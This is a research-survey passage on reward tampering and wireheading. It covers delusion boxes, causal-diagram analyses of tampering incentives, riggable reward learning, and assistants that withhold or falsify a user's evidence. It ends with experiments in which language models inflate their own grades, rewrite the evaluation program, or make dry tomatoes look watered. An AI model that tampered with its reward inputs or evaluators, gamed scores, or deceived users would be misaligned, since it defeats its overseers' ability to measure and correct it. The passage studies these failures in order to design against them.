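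Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But an agent's model could be wrong only about the agent's own effect on the camera. This failure could be much harder to notice, because the agent's owner would see one good photograph after another.

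### Tracing the causes of a score

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to find out which designs leave an agent with a reason to tamper. In these diagrams, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises, and circles are all other variables. A solid arrow runs from a cause to something it may affect. A dotted arrow runs into a decision from something the agent knows when it decides.

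An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a utility node. If every chain from the variable to a utility node passes through the agent's own later decisions, its only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. If a sponsor values photographs, a chain runs from her action to the photograph and then directly to her utility, whereas if she values the plaque, the photograph matters only through what she decides after seeing it.

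The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that one variable might affect another. They also assume that the agent interprets its evidence correctly, so their conclusions don't apply to the agent whose likelihood didn't account for staged evidence.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward-function tampering, an agent improperly changes the function that scores outcomes. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. In input tampering, an agent improperly changes the information that the function receives. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without going anywhere.

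Their grid of rocks and diamonds has a version for each kind of tampering. In one version, the agent can step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement-learning agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In the other version, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can step on a tile that adds a picture of a diamond to its view, as if it had taped the picture to its camera. It gets the highest score by covering all four squares with pictures and walking to the goal area.

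The table compares five designs that avoid one or both kinds of tampering.

| Design | What the agent maximises | Main assumptions | Incentive removed | Incentive left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The score its present reward function gives to future states | The function scores only states, affects the world only through the agent's actions, and tells the agent nothing about how the world will change | To install a function that is easier to satisfy | To prevent changes to the function, if the agent plans for what it will do after a change |
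| Direct learning | The intended reward, a hidden variable that it learns about from the user's data | The data affect the world only through the agent's actions, don't affect the reward, and are informative only about the intended reward; the designer supplies the likelihood | To bias the data | To get more informative data, perhaps by interrogating the user |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | The function meets the conditions for current-reward-function optimisation, and users update functions in the same way in the real and imagined cases | To change the goal by influencing the real function | To find out what the imagined function would have been |
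| History-based rewards | A score for the history of actions and observations | Some fixed policy reliably completes the task, and the designer can write a function that rewards doing so | To fake the inputs | To use any trick the function fails to detect |
| Belief-based rewards | A score for the agent's credences about the hidden state | The function interprets the credences correctly, and observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done | To fake the inputs | To preserve the model behind the credences, if the agent plans for what it will do after a change |

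Current-reward-function optimisation has two versions. On the grid, an agent that takes into account that a new function would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps pushing rocks. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its present function has no reason to avoid the user, who then corrects the function, so the agent ends up gathering diamonds. Either agent may still have a reason to change its function if others can read it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.

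Dewey's construction gives a history-based function whenever some fixed policy reliably completes the task. On the grid, that function would reward the agent only for stepping up, then right, and then stopping. A more useful function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, which is difficult when the agent can change its own observations.

Belief-based rewards, Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's proposal, raise a new problem because they depend on how the agent represents its beliefs. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the names are on the plaque and represents this as (0.9, 0.1), where the first number is its credence that they are there. Its reward is 10 times the first number, or 9. After further training, its new model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), but the reward is still calculated from the first number. The reward falls to 1, although neither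 the plaque nor the evidence has changed. The agent's behaviour reverses, because it can now raise its reward by hiring someone who leaves the names off.

A designer can prevent the reversal by updating the reward function together with the model. Otherwise, an agent that foresees the reversal has a reason to preserve its old model, even if the new one would be more accurate. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no reason to preserve the old one, but it will still behave wrongly once the model changes.

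Everitt and colleagues also point out that a belief state contains only what the agent can infer from its history. Training a model only to predict observations does not push it to represent anything that no future observation could reveal. The model might represent the plaque before the launch, because an engineer could inspect it, but might not afterwards, and the reward function would then lack the input it needs. Belief-based rewards are therefore best suited to goals about hidden states that the agent can sometimes check.

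Everitt and colleagues show that designers can combine these methods so that, under reasonable assumptions, the agent has no reason to tamper in either way. Designers still have to specify a good reward function.

### Rigging what the goal turns out to be

An agent that is unsure of its goal can also try to influence which goal it learns. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this from direct wireheading, in which an agent deludes itself to score well on a utility function it already has. They also note that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, as when a person wants to be unaware of bad news, so defining utility on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it.

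The aunt's diary shows the difference between learning a goal and rigging it. Suppose the sponsor has a credence of 0.5 in θ1 and hasn't read the diary. If her goal is to do what her aunt wanted, reading it gives her an expected utility of 7.5, as before. She would learn nothing from forging an entry, so she would then hire S, for an expected utility of 5.5. But if her goal is to do whatever is written in the diary when she hires someone, she can write that only the names matter and hire H, for an expected utility of 9.

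Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors define the relevant properties in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the environment:

P(θ | h) = Σ P(θ | w) · P(w | h), summed over the possible environments w

This matches redescription, which makes the correct utility hypothesis part of the state of the world. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function, weighted by probability, is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

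In the main example, a child asks one parent for career advice and adopts the goal that parent recommends. The banker's goal is easy to achieve and worth 10, while the doctor's goal is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent still determines the goal whenever the parents would disagree. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the result by choosing whom to ask.

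Rigging can lead the child to choose an option that is worse under both goals. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever goal is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward under every possible goal in this way.

But an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

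A counterfactual goal can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent that has to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can change its goal by replacing the function with its own. If it instead has to maximise the function that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, replacing the function doesn't change its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where one square held money, worth 10 to a banker, and another held a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopted the goal recommended by the first parent it visited. Before that visit, it gave each goal a probability of 1/2. A counterfactual agent pursued the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother. The table gives the average reward for each answer the mother could give.

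| What the agent knew about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money: 9.5 | Took the money: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money: −0.1 | Took the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each was equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was closer, and followed his advice: 2.45 | Asked the mother and followed her advice: 5.0 |

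When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent knew this but avoided asking. As long as it didn't ask, it still gave the banker's goal a probability of 1/2 and valued its plan at 4.9.

The counterfactual agent succeeded partly because both its goal and the experiment's scores treated the mother's answer as correct. The experiment shows how an agent can fall short of a standard that someone has fixed in advance, but it does not show which standard to fix. Armstrong and his co-authors also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand.

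### Interfering with someone else's evidence

An agent with a goal about a hidden state may have no reason to deceive itself but a good reason to deceive others, because their decisions can affect that state. Suppose the launch company will have H replace any plaque that looks blank in a photograph. A sponsor who is certain of θ1 and has hired S could send in a photograph of a blank plaque. This would raise her expected utility from 5 to 9 and leave her own beliefs accurate.

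In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an artificial assistant would ever interfere with the observations of a person whose goal it shares. In their model, only the person knows the exact goal, and both she and the assistant see only part of the world. The assistant's action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first, for example by discarding details, but not the first from the second.

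An assistant may interfere with a user's evidence to pass on something it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which will work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions, so that she chooses one that works. Hiding versions removes information from the list, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's policy as a whole rather than by each action. The assistant also has no need for individual actions that interfere if it can send messages freely or knows nothing that the user doesn't.

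An assistant may also interfere with evidence to find out what the user wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and a little about the brand of its ordinary processors. If she has to choose between two computers without graphics processors, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. An assistant that will later choose computers for her could falsely describe one of them as having graphics processors and learn from her choice what she cares about most. If she and the assistant can communicate freely, they can do equally well without this deception.

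The user's mistakes also give the assistant a reason to tamper with evidence. In another example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells the user which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. If she makes Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average with the summary, because she chooses between expected values of 4 and 0. With the manual, she makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and she gets 3.86 on average. The assistant therefore does better by withholding the manual, even if neither of them has private information.

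This advantage is small and depends on the model of her mistakes, but the results about communication don't rule it out, because they assume that she chooses optimally. Emmons and colleagues note that if she knows the assistant's policy, interference can leave her less certain without making her credences systematically wrong. If she doesn't know the policy, her credences could become systematically wrong. So an assistant that shares her goal may still not show her everything it could.

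### Experiments with trained systems

The agents discussed so far maximise an objective that someone wrote down. Developers instead train language models by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, and it isn't obvious whether the resulting model pursues the task, pursues the recorded score, or has any goal that definite.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the reward was an external measure of accuracy. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

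When the grade was the reward, one of the models soon graded its summaries at about 0.95, while their measured accuracy was about 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. On average, the models' grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they didn't determine the reward, and linking the two raised this gap to about 0.92. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. The other model inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right, so a system can pursue the score and still do some of the task.

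Africa and Ting prove that this inflation is optimal for an agent that maximises the recorded score, because a false grade always yields 1, which is more than honest work can ever yield. The result closely resembles Ring and Orseau's argument about a reinforcement-learning agent that is sure it has a delusion box. In the experiment, ordinary training found this strategy in a few hundred rounds, though the strategy required only writing a higher number. Africa and Ting caution that larger models may behave differently.

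*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a setting for studying reward-function tampering, in which a language model in training can rewrite the program that evaluates its work. The rewritten program may return high scores whether or not the solutions are correct. Its authors chose this setting because it makes tampering easy to observe. They don't claim that it is typical, since developers can simply deny a model access to its tests.

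In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four larger models on text versions of small grid environments. In one, Tomato Watering, an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, and the hidden reward depends on whether they are watered. The models had no training on the task, and their results were averaged over 100 episodes.

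| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Three of the models scored much higher on how the tomatoes looked than on how many they had watered. But the prompts didn't mention the objective or the rewards, so a model could have changed how the tomatoes looked without preferring the appearance to the reality. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps of a track in a different environment, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without that instruction, so missing instructions explain only part of the difference.

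High scores can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked onto it. The score alone would have suggested that it accepted shutdown, but Çağatan and Zhao found the mistake by reading its reasoning.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward, because the models settled on strategies that brought reward early and didn't discover the intended ones. This is evidence that training on a recorded score needn't produce a system that pursues the task. It is less informative about tampering with evidence, because the training environments didn't include Tomato Watering.

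None of these experiments tests an agent whose objective depends on a hidden state. The closest is Africa and Ting's self-grading condition, which resembles a belief-based reward if we treat the grade as the model's estimate of the quality of its work. In Hibbard's design, the agent's evidence and model determine such an estimate, and the agent can raise it only by changing the world or learning more. In the experiment, the grade was another output that training could push up. A developer who wants to reward a system for its beliefs about a hidden state therefore has to prevent the reward from training those beliefs.
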